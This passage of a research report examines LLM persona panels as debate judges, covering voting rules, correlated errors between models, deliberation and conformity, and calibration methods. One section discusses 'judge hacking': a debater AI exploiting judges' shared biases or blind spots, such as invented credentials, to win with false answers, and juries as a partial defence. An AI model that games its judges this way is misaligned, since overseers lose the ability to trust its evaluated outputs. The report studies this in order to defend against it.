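With *s* at one half, disagreement within groups and differences between them would each fall to a quarter. Answers about interest in politics roughly fit this pattern. On most of the other questions, variation due to the profile grew while the rest shrank, so something else must have exaggerated the profile's effect. The leading explanation is that the models tend to rely on the fact closest in meaning to the question, but this describes the behaviour without identifying its cause.

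### Whether more randomness restores disagreement

An obvious reply is that flattening is a matter of settings. A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses among possible outputs. If an answer has probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to

$$p^{1/T}.$$

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more common. Suppose the student persona rejects the law with a probability of 99%, while 70% of real students would. A temperature of 2 lowers the persona's rate to 91%, and reaching 70% requires a temperature of about 5.4. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to an answer that 60% of another group would give, the temperature for that group would have to be about 17. No single setting corrects both groups, and no setting can change which answer is more likely on a yes-or-no question. A temperature that high would also turn any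 written explanation into nonsense, unless the researcher applied it only to the verdict.

Tests of higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, have been discouraging. Lam and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and still got no variation on eight questions in more than 60,000 simulated responses. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that higher temperatures made answers more varied, but still less varied than people's. Peng and colleagues got their best overall results with GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. However, they were mainly judging how well simulated twins matched the individuals they represented, and random variation makes that match worse.

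Adding randomness to a persona's answers would not reproduce the way people disagree, even if it produced the right amount of variation. A nurse who opposes the law usually has a reason that also shapes her view of the safeguards and of the next case. A persona that opposes it by chance has no such reason and may support it on the next run. When Suchecki and Florès put the same questions three times to 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that profiles leave unexplained. That model does not let users change the temperature, so they could not test whether higher settings would produce more variation.

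### Whether richer personas restore it

The other reply, that thin descriptions produce stereotypes and more detail would restore individual differences, is only partly supported. Peng and colleagues found that twins with a full record varied more than personas with only demographic facts, but still less than people. A summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well on every measure. Morris and colleagues also report that giving personas more information does not reliably help.

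Adding detail to personas can restore the right amount of disagreement within a group for the wrong reason. In the earlier example, 60% of nurses support the law. Suppose half of the nurses trust doctors to follow the safeguards, and support is 75% among them and 45% among the rest. If a designer adds this fact to the personas and each one gives the majority answer for its half, support becomes 100% among those who trust doctors and 0% among the rest, or 50% overall.

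The nurse personas vary about as much as real nurses do, with a variance of 0.25 compared with 0.24. They no longer seem flattened, but trust in doctors explains all of the disagreement among them and only about 9% of it among real nurses. The personas now caricature nurses who distrust doctors instead of nurses in general.

Removing the dominant facts does not solve the problem either. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each question, the variation due to the profile fell by about half. The answers bunched together more instead of becoming more individual, and the model relied on a few of the remaining facts. When they withheld only the most influential fact, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

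## Combining the verdicts of several persona judges

A panel of persona judges would need rules even if each persona varied as much as the people it represents. Its designer has to choose which viewpoints to include, how much weight to give each one, whether the judges vote separately or confer first, and whether to publish a single verdict or the full breakdown of votes. Any of these choices can change the outcome of the same debate.

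### One debate under three rules

Suppose five persona judges read the assisted-dying debate, each representing one group in an invented public. The last column gives the share of each group's real members who would support the law after the same debate.

| Persona | Group's share of the public | Persona's verdict | Real support in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker, not religious | 40% | For | 55% |
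| Retired nurse | 15% | For | 60% |
| Conservative retiree | 25% | Against | 30% |
| Disability campaigner | 12% | Against | 35% |
| Devout student | 8% | Against | 10% |

If every persona has one vote, the law loses by three to two. If votes are weighted by group size, the law wins with 55%. If any group may block a verdict it finds unacceptable, the student blocks approval, and the office worker, who watched a parent die in pain, blocks rejection. The panel then has no verdict, so the result depends on what happens by default. If the existing ban stays in force, the law's opponents get what they wanted.

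The 55% also counts all office workers as approving of the law, although 45% of them would reject it. Weighting each group's real support by its size puts public support at 43.5%, so the law loses. A panel can therefore get the public's verdict wrong even if every persona correctly gives its group's majority view and every weight is accurate.

Equal votes are reasonable for comparing viewpoints, but they let a designer change the result by splitting one viewpoint between two personas. Weighting votes by population prevents this but leaves the student with almost no influence. A right to object would protect the student's group, but panels would often deadlock on contested questions.

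### Choosing the members

Small panels drawn at random from the public often leave out minority groups. A group that makes up 8% of the public, for example, would be missing from 56% of seven-member panels (0.92⁷ ≈ 0.56).

Courts face a related problem. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) describes how American courts start with a random group of citizens and, everywhere except Arizona, let each side strike some of them. If 30 people in a pool of 100 belong to a minority, a litigant who expects them to be hostile can strike them, leaving too few on the jury. An alternative called affirmative selection reduces that problem but can give the minority too many seats.

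A persona panel has no litigants, but a model's refusals to answer in character can have the same effect as strikes.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) made panel composition an explicit setting in software that detects toxic comments. Developers of such software usually pay several people to label each comment, then train a classifier on the majority label. The classifier therefore learns the largest group's view without anyone having decided that it should.

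Their system keeps every annotator's labels and learns to predict how each person would rate a new comment. A moderator sets the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men divided equally among four racial groups. The software fills the seats with matching simulated annotators and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with other juries of the same makeup and takes the median of the averages, so that the verdict depends less on which individuals were chosen.

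The moderator can see how each juror voted and how many juries of the same composition would have decided differently. The system can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the decision. It can choose a different jury for each comment, such as one with more religious members when the comment is about religion.

Eighteen moderators of online communities put together juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries representative of the dataset would have had. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. This is good evidence that a jury's composition affects how even short comments are classified. It does not show that the new classifications were better, because people disagree about what counts as toxic.

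Gordon and colleagues' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. Because it models individuals, two simulated women can disagree as two real women did. But the system needed many comments that real people had already labelled, and designers often use personas because they have no such data.

### Why seven personas are not seven judges

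The usual argument for adding judges comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time, and the judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Seven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time will reach the correct verdict by majority vote 87% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

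Real panels usually fall between these extremes. To find out where, a researcher can score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculate *r*, the average correlation between two judges' scores. If each judge's scores have variance σ², the average of *n* judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

The average of *n*<sub>eff</sub> independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

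$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

With seven judges and an error correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent judges is 7/(1 + 6 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Adding personas would barely help, because at that correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

No published study appears to have measured how strongly errors correlate between personas on the same model. The nearest evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two responses. In the main panel, five small open models each judged with two styles of prompt. On the main dataset, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style did. A persona changes more than the style of a prompt, so judges with different personas might share fewer errors, but every persona on a model still relies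 on that model's knowledge and has its blind spots.

Several studies have measured correlations between models. The table includes results from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
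| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 items. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, which would have happened less than once with independent judges. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap, even with access to the correct answers. People also shared some mistakes, but less often. By the same measure, their labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

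Choosing models from different companies may only slightly reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models were also more likely to agree when both were wrong.

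Some shared "errors" are not mistakes. Kohli used the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer, so a model that sided with a large minority was marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question on which all four models tested chose the same answer, which differed from the official one, and suggests that some of these questions may be flawed.

Because its members' errors overlap, a panel often does no better than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. But identifying the best judge requires an answer key, so a designer can't replace the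 panel with its best member when no key exists.

Because judges' errors overlap, counting each vote as a separate observation also makes results look more certain than they are. For example, ten judges who each compare two systems on 100 examples would yield 1,000 observations. In up to 28% of such comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between the systems when they counted votes this way, but not when they treated each example as one observation. The same problem applies to a persona panel that judges 100 debates.

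A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good panel either. Two judges who always disagree, as personas with opposite assigned beliefs might, have an error correlation of −1. As the correlation approaches −1, the effective number of judges grows without limit, because the variance of their average vote shrinks to zero. At −1 the average is always one half, which gives no information about which side is right.

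### What voting added

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of people and of models in their experiment on technology debates. The same-model panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true general belief about the topic and some with a false one. The judges in the diverse panels came from five models, and each also had a random demographic persona. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

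| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| People deliberating | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Three judges, same model, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | |
| Seven judges, same model, majority vote | 52.5 | 56.3 | |
| Three judges, same model, forced consensus | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
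| Seven judges, same model, deliberating | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Three judges, diverse, deliberating | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Seven judges, diverse, deliberating | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The 64.3% for diverse panels is not directly comparable with the 56.3% for voting, because the rows for voting and forced consensus count group decisions, while the other rows count each judge separately.

People's votes improved by about 19 points, but the debate itself produced most of that gain. The researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate alone, and those people improved individually by about 13 points. Majority voting then amplified the change. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

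$$3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which is below *p* when *p* is under one half and above it when *p* is over one half. An individual improvement from 46% to 59%, for example, becomes a group improvement from 44% to 63%, close to the observed result.

The model panels gained little from voting, and neither increase was statistically significant. Their composition mattered far more. After the debate, panels were right 95% of the time when two of the three judges had the true belief, but only 12% of the time when two had the false one. Changing one judge's assigned belief was enough to turn one kind of panel into the other, so the vote mostly reflected which belief the researchers had given to the majority.

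Human judges did best when their votes were weighted by confidence. With the same weighting, the seven-judge model panel scored 62.1%, compared with 63.1% before the debate, so the debate did not improve its score. This weighting has a further problem for persona judges, because the models were more confident in answers that matched their assigned beliefs. On a value question, a persona whose description makes it sound certain could receive more weight than one described as thoughtful, even if the people they represent feel equally strongly.

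### How deliberation treats a minority

After the debate, some panels discussed it for three rounds before the judges gave final verdicts. In same-model panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those figures were 54% and 5%. Carro and colleagues interpret these changes as conformity to the majority view.

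Judges who conformed to the majority did not consistently move toward the correct answer. In same-model panels of seven, minority judges who held the correct answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who held a wrong one switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels of seven, minority judges abandoned the correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. This difference helps explain why deliberation raised the diverse panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not help the same-model panels.

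Forced consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a true-belief majority did worse. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases. That rule could account for most of the five-point fall, which weakens the evidence that judges argued one another out of correct answers.

The benefit of diversity is also hard to interpret. The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and demographic personas, so the personas' share of the gain is unknown and could be zero. Judges in diverse panels also followed their assigned false beliefs less closely to begin with, which may have made them easier to correct. The debate first lowered the seven-judge panels' accuracy, so they finished only three points above where they started.

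Separating the two factors would take two more kinds of panel, one with different personas on the same model and one with different models and no personas. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting with diverse panels, so it is unclear whether those panels needed to deliberate. *SLMJury* gives some reason to doubt it, since none of its discussions between models beat the strongest participant judging alone. However, it tested only one discussion format, on questions with a right answer.

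Deliberation did not make people more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. The confidence that panel members report after a discussion may therefore overstate how much they learned from it.

On a factual question, giving way to a majority can be sensible, because the others may know something the dissenter doesn't. The devout student has much less reason to give way on assisted dying, because six other judges' support for the law is not evidence against his belief that life is a trust from God. If he does, the panel reports an agreement that does not exist among the people it represents. When panels of three were forced to reach consensus, the lone dissenter gave way more than half the time.

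Deliberation can also change a value judgment for a good reason, such as when another judge proposes a safeguard that addresses the nurse's worry about coercion. To distinguish this from conformity, a researcher could show a persona the same arguments twice, once with most of the panel in favour and once with most of it against. A persona that follows the majority both times is probably conforming. Recording every verdict before and after the discussion would at least preserve the original disagreement.

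### Juries as a defence against judge hacking

Judge hacking exploits the systematic errors that human supervisors make. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes of these errors. Voudouris calls his jury proposal "debate-by-jury". Voudouris, Witte and Akata developed the theoretical argument for it in 2026.

UK AISI suggests assuming that a judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones. If ε is 10%, a debater that can steer the debate has that 10% to aim for. With three jurors whose errors are independent, a majority is wrong on

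$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 2.8\%$$

of questions, and with seven jurors on about 0.3%. A capable debater could still search for the remaining questions, so the jury makes judge hacking harder without ruling it out. If all the jurors have the same blind spots, the debater still has the full 10% to aim for.

A jury can even be wrong more often than a single juror. Suppose a topic triggers a bias the jurors share, so that each is wrong 60% of the time. Even if they are otherwise independent, the majority vote of seven jurors will be wrong 71% of the time. Voudouris also warns that combining votes can amplify a shared bias.

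Voudouris had human jurors in mind, and the argument applies only partly to personas on one model. Different personas may protect against appeals to a particular set of values, because an argument that flatters the student's faith is unlikely to work on a nurse who isn't religious. Personas offer less protection against weaknesses in the model itself. If the model gives too much weight to impressive credentials, a debater that invents some could win over every persona at once. Using several models should help, but the correlation of 0.56 between three leading ones suggests the benefit would be small.

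The voting rule also affects what debaters learn. A debater that needs four votes out of seven can learn which four judges are easiest to persuade and ignore the other three. If any judge can block a verdict, the debater has to answer objections from all seven.

The panel experiments do not test any of this directly, because the debaters were not trained against the judges. Testing the defence would require training some debaters against a single judge and others against several kinds of jury, then comparing how often each group learned to win with false answers.

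### When accuracy is no guide

A panel meant to find a right answer needs almost the opposite design from one meant to record a disagreement over values. When there is a right answer, disagreement is a sign that at least one judge is wrong, so it makes sense to give accurate judges more weight, remove weak ones and combine the rest into a single verdict. On a question of values such as assisted dying, doing the same would remove the disagreement that the panel was supposed to show.

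The effective number of judges also needs a different interpretation when a debate has no correct answer, because error correlations can't be calculated and agreement between personas is not necessarily a fault. If real nurses and real students reach the same verdict in 80% of debates, their personas should do so too, so agreement in 95% of debates would be too high and 50% too low. The improvement from 58.3% to 64.3% in diverse panels doesn't show whether they would represent a moral disagreement better than uniform ones.

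For a value question, the most informative report includes every judge's verdict and reasons and explains how the designer chose the personas. The display in *Jury Learning* is a useful example because it shows who disagreed and how easily a different jury could have reversed the decision. A training procedure may still need a single number, and an average keeps more information than a majority rule. A majority rule gives the same reward for a 4–3 vote as for a unanimous one, while an average gives 0.57 for the first and 1 for the second. The 0.57 is not by itself an estimate of public support.

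Many debates combine both kinds of question. In a debate on assisted dying, a designer could ask a panel of different models without personas whether two doctors can detect coercion, then give the panel's finding to the persona judges before they decide on the law. Their verdicts would show what each persona's values imply if the finding is true, but would not predict the verdicts of real nurses who distrust it.

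## Methods for making personas more faithful

Researchers have tried to make personas more faithful by changing the question, training the model on real people's answers, giving it more information about each person, or correcting the results afterwards. Nearly all the tests used surveys, so it is uncertain how much any of these methods would improve debate verdicts.

### Asking for the whole distribution

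To estimate how devout students would divide on the assisted-dying law, a designer can run the student persona 100 times, or ask the model once what percentage of such students would accept the law after reading the transcript. The single question needs no human data. It also avoids a known weakness of personas, where a model can correctly estimate how a group divides but still give the same answer every time it plays a member.

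*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". In a test with a biased coin, the probabilities models assigned to each outcome were badly calibrated. The percentages they wrote out were much closer to the true odds, as was a written series of 30 flips. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used written percentages, partly because a short series adds sampling error.

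Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared two approaches using profiles of 2,414 Turkish survey respondents. In four scenarios, a model either stated how the population would divide or made one choice for each of 40 characters. The most popular option got 36% in the stated distributions and 69% in the characters' choices. No real people had faced these scenarios, so it is unknown which figure was more accurate. On real survey questions, however, stated distributions matched people's answers better by 7 to 10 points out of 100 in three model families.

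The personas' answers had about half the standard deviation of people's answers, while the stated distributions had a standard deviation 26% to 37% larger than people's. Narrowing the stated distributions without changing their average reduced the excess to 11%.

Recall is a more serious problem. When asked to predict a past national election, the model came within about 5 points of the official result, but Özkan attributes this to recall, since the result was well known before the model's training ended. A model judging a new debate has no published result to draw on. Claims about subgroups were also weak. An irrelevant change to the prompt moved the model's answer by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13 points from a relevant change.

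A percentage doesn't provide individual judges or their reasons, so Özkan proposes estimating the distribution of answers first and then assigning answers to personas according to their profiles. If the model estimates that 30% of students would accept the law, a designer could give that verdict to 30 of 100 student personas and ask each for its reasons. If the designer chose the 30 whose profiles fit best, verdicts would depend entirely on profiles, which is one of the errors the method should fix. Drawing the 30 at random, with higher odds for those who fit better, would leave some disagreement among similar students.

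### Fine-tuning on survey results

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on the answers of whole groups. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 American groups to each. For every question and group, the model gives each answer *a* a probability *p*(*a*), and training reduces its distance from the real share *h*(*a*):

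$$\sum_a h(a)\,\log_2\frac{h(a)}{p(a)}.$$

This penalises false unanimity heavily. If 70% of students reject the law, a model that predicts 99% rejection gets a penalty of 1.12, while a model that predicts 40% rejection, and so gets the majority wrong, gets a penalty of only 0.27.

The researchers tested four base models on questions from other Pew surveys. For Llama 3 70B, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094. The distance between two samples of real people was 0.031. The researchers report reductions of 32% to 46% across the models, although their published averages imply at most 40%. The gains extended to groups missing from the training data, such as people over 65, and to a survey by another organisation.

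Even so, the remaining error was about three times the difference between two human samples. More data of the same kind would reduce it slowly. A quarter of the dataset produced about three quarters of the gain, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's error only to 0.07.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's answers closer to a group's without teaching it much about that group in particular. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used a similar method on 65 countries and, as a control, replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. For Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning raised the match with people's answers (where 1 is perfect) from 0.613 to 0.823. With the wrong country in the prompt, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.786, so about four fifths of the gain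 came from learning how people in general answer such questions.

When tested on African countries it had not trained on, the same model scored 0.881 on familiar questions and 0.783 on new ones. A debate usually raises a new question, so the lower score is the better guide to performance there. Cao and colleagues also found that even fine-tuned models' answers varied less between countries than the real survey responses did, and they warn that their models are suitable only for predicting survey distributions.

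Training on experiments may transfer better to debates, because participants often respond to something they have just read. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes work by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models on about 2.9 million responses from experiments. On new experiments, the models' errors were 26% and 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

Another approach trains a separate model for each kind of person. Dahiya (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, describes a system that the company Semilattice built to simulate small merchants who take card payments. The system needs a large collection of public writing. One model learns to tell authors apart by their text, and the system then groups all the writing around a set of well-documented individuals. For each group, it trains an adapter, a set of extra parameters, on the group's writing and on survey answers that a model inferred from that writing.

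The 400 groups had a median score of 0.775 on the accuracy measure that Peng and colleagues used for digital twins, slightly above the twins' 0.748. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the questions were different and the "real" answers were partly a model's interpretation of what people had written. Predictions were still too positive by 0.44 of a scale position on average. Dahiya leaves the question of whether the groups together reproduce a population's spread of opinion for later work.

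### Interviews with real people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI conduct voice interviews of about two hours each with 1,052 American adults, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants then completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's interview transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

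The study's first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the researchers got this figure by dividing the simulations' accuracy by people's own consistency over two weeks, so the simulations gave the right answer less than 85% of the time. The same adjustment raised the digital twins' score from 75% to 92%.

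The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations and reports unadjusted accuracy on 150 survey questions. The last column shows each figure divided by 79.5%.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
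| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

A method that ignores the individual reaches a normalised score of 75%, so a score of 76% is almost no evidence that a persona captures the individual. The interview raised accuracy 9 points above the demographic persona's. Most of that gain remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, which left accuracy at 67.1%, so a shorter interview might be enough.

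This looks more encouraging than the result from Peng and colleagues, whose twins gained no significant accuracy from 500 earlier answers. The topics may explain much of the difference. Park's interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. They did not help predict choices in the economic games, where no simulation beat the sample average. An interview used to build a nurse persona for the assisted-dying debate would ideally cover dying patients, their families and doctors as well as the nurse's life in general.

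Combining interviews with survey answers also reduced flattening and caricature. The standard deviation of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human figure, and the average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among people. But the personas still greatly exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments, which is the error most relevant to debate. In the five experiments, the median exaggeration was a factor of 8.2 for demographic personas and 4.9 for the richer ones. If debates work similarly, a persona with accurate opinions could still be far too easy to persuade.

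Park and colleagues got the best accuracy, 75.2%, by fine-tuning a smaller open model on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. Fine-tuning with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so training did not make up for having less information about the person.

### Profiles drawn from past judgments

A person's past verdicts may reveal more about how they judge than their life story does. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), by Sorensen and colleagues, starts with a person's past ratings. One model reads them and writes a short description of the values that would explain them, and another uses that description to predict the person's ratings of new items. For example, after reading the nurse's verdicts on several medical dilemmas, a model might write that she puts patients' wishes first but distrusts relatives who stand to inherit.

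The profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in the original ratings and were more informative than demographics. Grouping people by profile also explained their ratings better than grouping them by the most predictive demographic traits. Seats on a panel could therefore represent ways of judging that people of any age or religion might share, such as wanting proof that safeguards work.

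A practical advantage of profiles is that people can read their own and object to it. The researchers had not yet asked whether people felt well represented, or studied how models handle conflicting values and how many ratings a good profile needs. Conflicting values matter especially on assisted dying, where the nurse's respect for choice and her fear of coercion support different verdicts.

### Reducing socially desirable answers

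Changing the wording is much cheaper than interviewing people. Chapala and colleagues labelled one answer to each of nine survey questions as the most socially desirable and measured how far personas leaned towards it compared with people. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no difference, the gap averaged between 0.12 and 0.22 in the three models, so the personas leaned further towards the socially desirable answers than people did.

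Asking what "this respondent" would think was the most reliable method, reducing the average size of the gap from 0.314 to 0.250 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.198 to 0.155 for GPT-4.1-mini. Also rewriting the questions in more neutral language did not consistently help further. Reversing the questions tended to make the match worse, and telling GPT-4.1-mini to value logic and objectivity increased its gap.

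The new wording can also make a persona less faithful. Llama 3.1 70B personas already supported gay marriage less often than people did, and the new wording lowered their support further. A designer therefore needs some human answers to know whether there is a bias to remove. On every question with a socially desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so what looks like politeness may partly be a political lean. For assisted dying, it isn't obvious which verdict would count as the polite one.

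For a persona judge, the equivalent change is to replace "You are a retired nurse. Who won?" with "What would this retired nurse conclude?" In the ChangeMyView experiment, asking for a prediction also made models harder to persuade, so a designer should check how the new wording affects changes of mind as well as the final verdict.

### Correcting with a small human sample

If a designer can recruit some real judges, they can estimate the personas' error and subtract it. Suppose nurse personas judge a large pool of debates about end-of-life law, and real nurses judge a random few of them. Let *H* be the nurses' average support for the proposed laws in those few debates, *P*<sub>few</sub> the personas' support in the same debates, and *P*<sub>rest</sub> the personas' support in all the others. The corrected estimate of nurses' support across the pool is

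$$\lambda P_{\text{rest}} + (H - \lambda P_{\text{few}}),$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the personas get.

Suppose the pool has 200 debates and nurses judge 20 of them. In those 20, the nurses' average support is 60% and the personas' is 78%, so the personas are 18 points too favourable. In the other 180, the personas' average support is 80%. With λ at 1, the estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%. With λ at 0.5, it is 40 + (60 − 39) = 61%, and with λ at 0, it is the nurses' 60%.

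In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) studied surveys rather than debates, and used 100 human answers to correct the simulated answers for everyone else. On a question about the Supreme Court, personas built from demographics missed the true average by 31%, and the correction reduced that error to 4.5%. Across three questions and four ways of simulating people, the correction reduced the average error from 35–86% to 3–5%.

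The estimates depended mostly on the human answers. The method automatically chose λ, the weight given to the personas, and it averaged about 0.05 on the Supreme Court question. Adding the personas to 100 human answers gave only the precision of asking 101 to 103 people. The best result was on a question about diet, where the precision matched that of asking 114 people.

There is a simple reason for the small gain. With *n* human answers, a very large number of personas and the best choice of λ, the estimate is as precise as one from

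$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people, where ρ is the correlation between personas' answers and those of the people they copy. At 0.2, about the average that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, 100 people are worth 104. Doubling their value would take a correlation of 0.71. Personas might do better at ranking debates than at ranking people, since some debates are more persuasive to almost everyone, but a researcher would have to measure that.

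Human answers can also be used to fine-tune the model, but the same answers cannot be used for both fine-tuning and correction, because a model's errors look smaller on answers it was trained on. With 1,000 answers to divide, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

The correction applies to an average and can be badly wrong for a single debate. If the personas' support in one debate is 10%, subtracting 18 points gives −8%. A correction estimated over everyone can also increase the error for a subgroup. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of the seven subgroups tested but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The correction also does not change the personas' own verdicts and reasons.

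The correction's main assumption is that the debates people judged are a random sample of the debates being corrected. This assumption fails on a new topic, so each new topic needs some human verdicts of its own. Suppose the designer applies the 18-point correction to a debate on compulsory vaccination, which 55% of nurses support but only 40% of the personas do. Subtracting 18 points gives 22%, which increases the error from 15 points to 33. This could happen in practice, because the Llama 3.1 70B personas leaned too far towards the desirable answer on some questions and too far away from it on others.

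### A proposed test for persona judges

The evidence suggests a test that researchers could run before relying on a persona judge. The proposed design uses two groups, devout students and the general public.

1. Choose three topics and prepare two debates on each. One debate should answer the students' main objection and the other the public's, so that a judge who responds to reasons should react differently to them.
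2. Recruit 800 people from each group. Each person reads one debate per topic, which gives every transcript 400 readers from each group. Before and after reading, they vote for or against and rate the proposal from 1 to 10. Afterwards they also give a reason.
3. Recruit another 200 people from each group to answer twice and read something unrelated in between. Participants in Park's study matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so some changes of mind have nothing to do with a debate.
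4. Give the persona judges the same transcripts and questions in the same order. Use several versions of each prompt, and run a default judge as well.
5. Use the human verdicts on two topics for any fine-tuning or correction, and test the result on the third. Repeat this with each topic held out in turn.

The researchers would then compare the average verdicts, the spread of ratings within each group, and the changes of mind. In this made-up result for one debate, two errors cancel each other out.

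| | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Support before the debate | 60% | 60% |
| Supporters who keep their view | 90% | 100% |
| Opponents who switch | 30% | 15% |
| Support after the debate | 66% | 66% |

The averages match at both points, but the personas never lose a supporter and win over only half as many opponents as they should. On another debate, where the weaker side makes a serious mistake, the same personas could miss a large fall in support. A test with 400 readers could detect this difference, because the margin of error is about 5 points for overall support and about 7 for the share of opponents who switch.

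The personas should also have to beat three baselines: the default judge, a prediction that nobody changes their mind, and the verdict of ten real members of the group. Finally, members of each group should read a mix of reasons from humans and personas, without knowing which is which, and mark any they think no member would give. If they reject the personas' reasons much more often than the human ones, the judge is misrepresenting the group even if its percentages are right.

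## Whether a simulated viewpoint can represent people

Suppose the student persona always reached the verdict a real devout student would reach after reading the same debate. If a health ministry put the assisted-dying law to a panel of such personas and followed the panel's verdict, it would have predicted the students' verdict correctly without hearing from any of them. Whether it would also have represented them depends on what representation requires.

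### Resembling people and answering to them

*The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, distinguishes several meanings of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Descriptive representation is resemblance, which a parliament has if its members share the public's experiences and interests. Formalistic representation concerns the arrangement between representatives and the people they represent, and consists of authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the process, such as an election, that gives representatives their position. Accountability is people's ability to punish a representative who ignores their wishes.

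An elected politician may have nothing in common with the voters and still be their representative until they choose another. Even a persona that resembles the students exactly is not their representative in this sense, because they did not appoint it and cannot dismiss it, while the ministry can do both.

Even if a persona perfectly predicted how the students would vote, it would still need their authorisation to represent them. Similarly, a perfect election forecast could not replace the election, because the vote is what gives the winner the right to govern. In practice, too, if the students doubted that the persona matched them, only asking real students could settle the matter.

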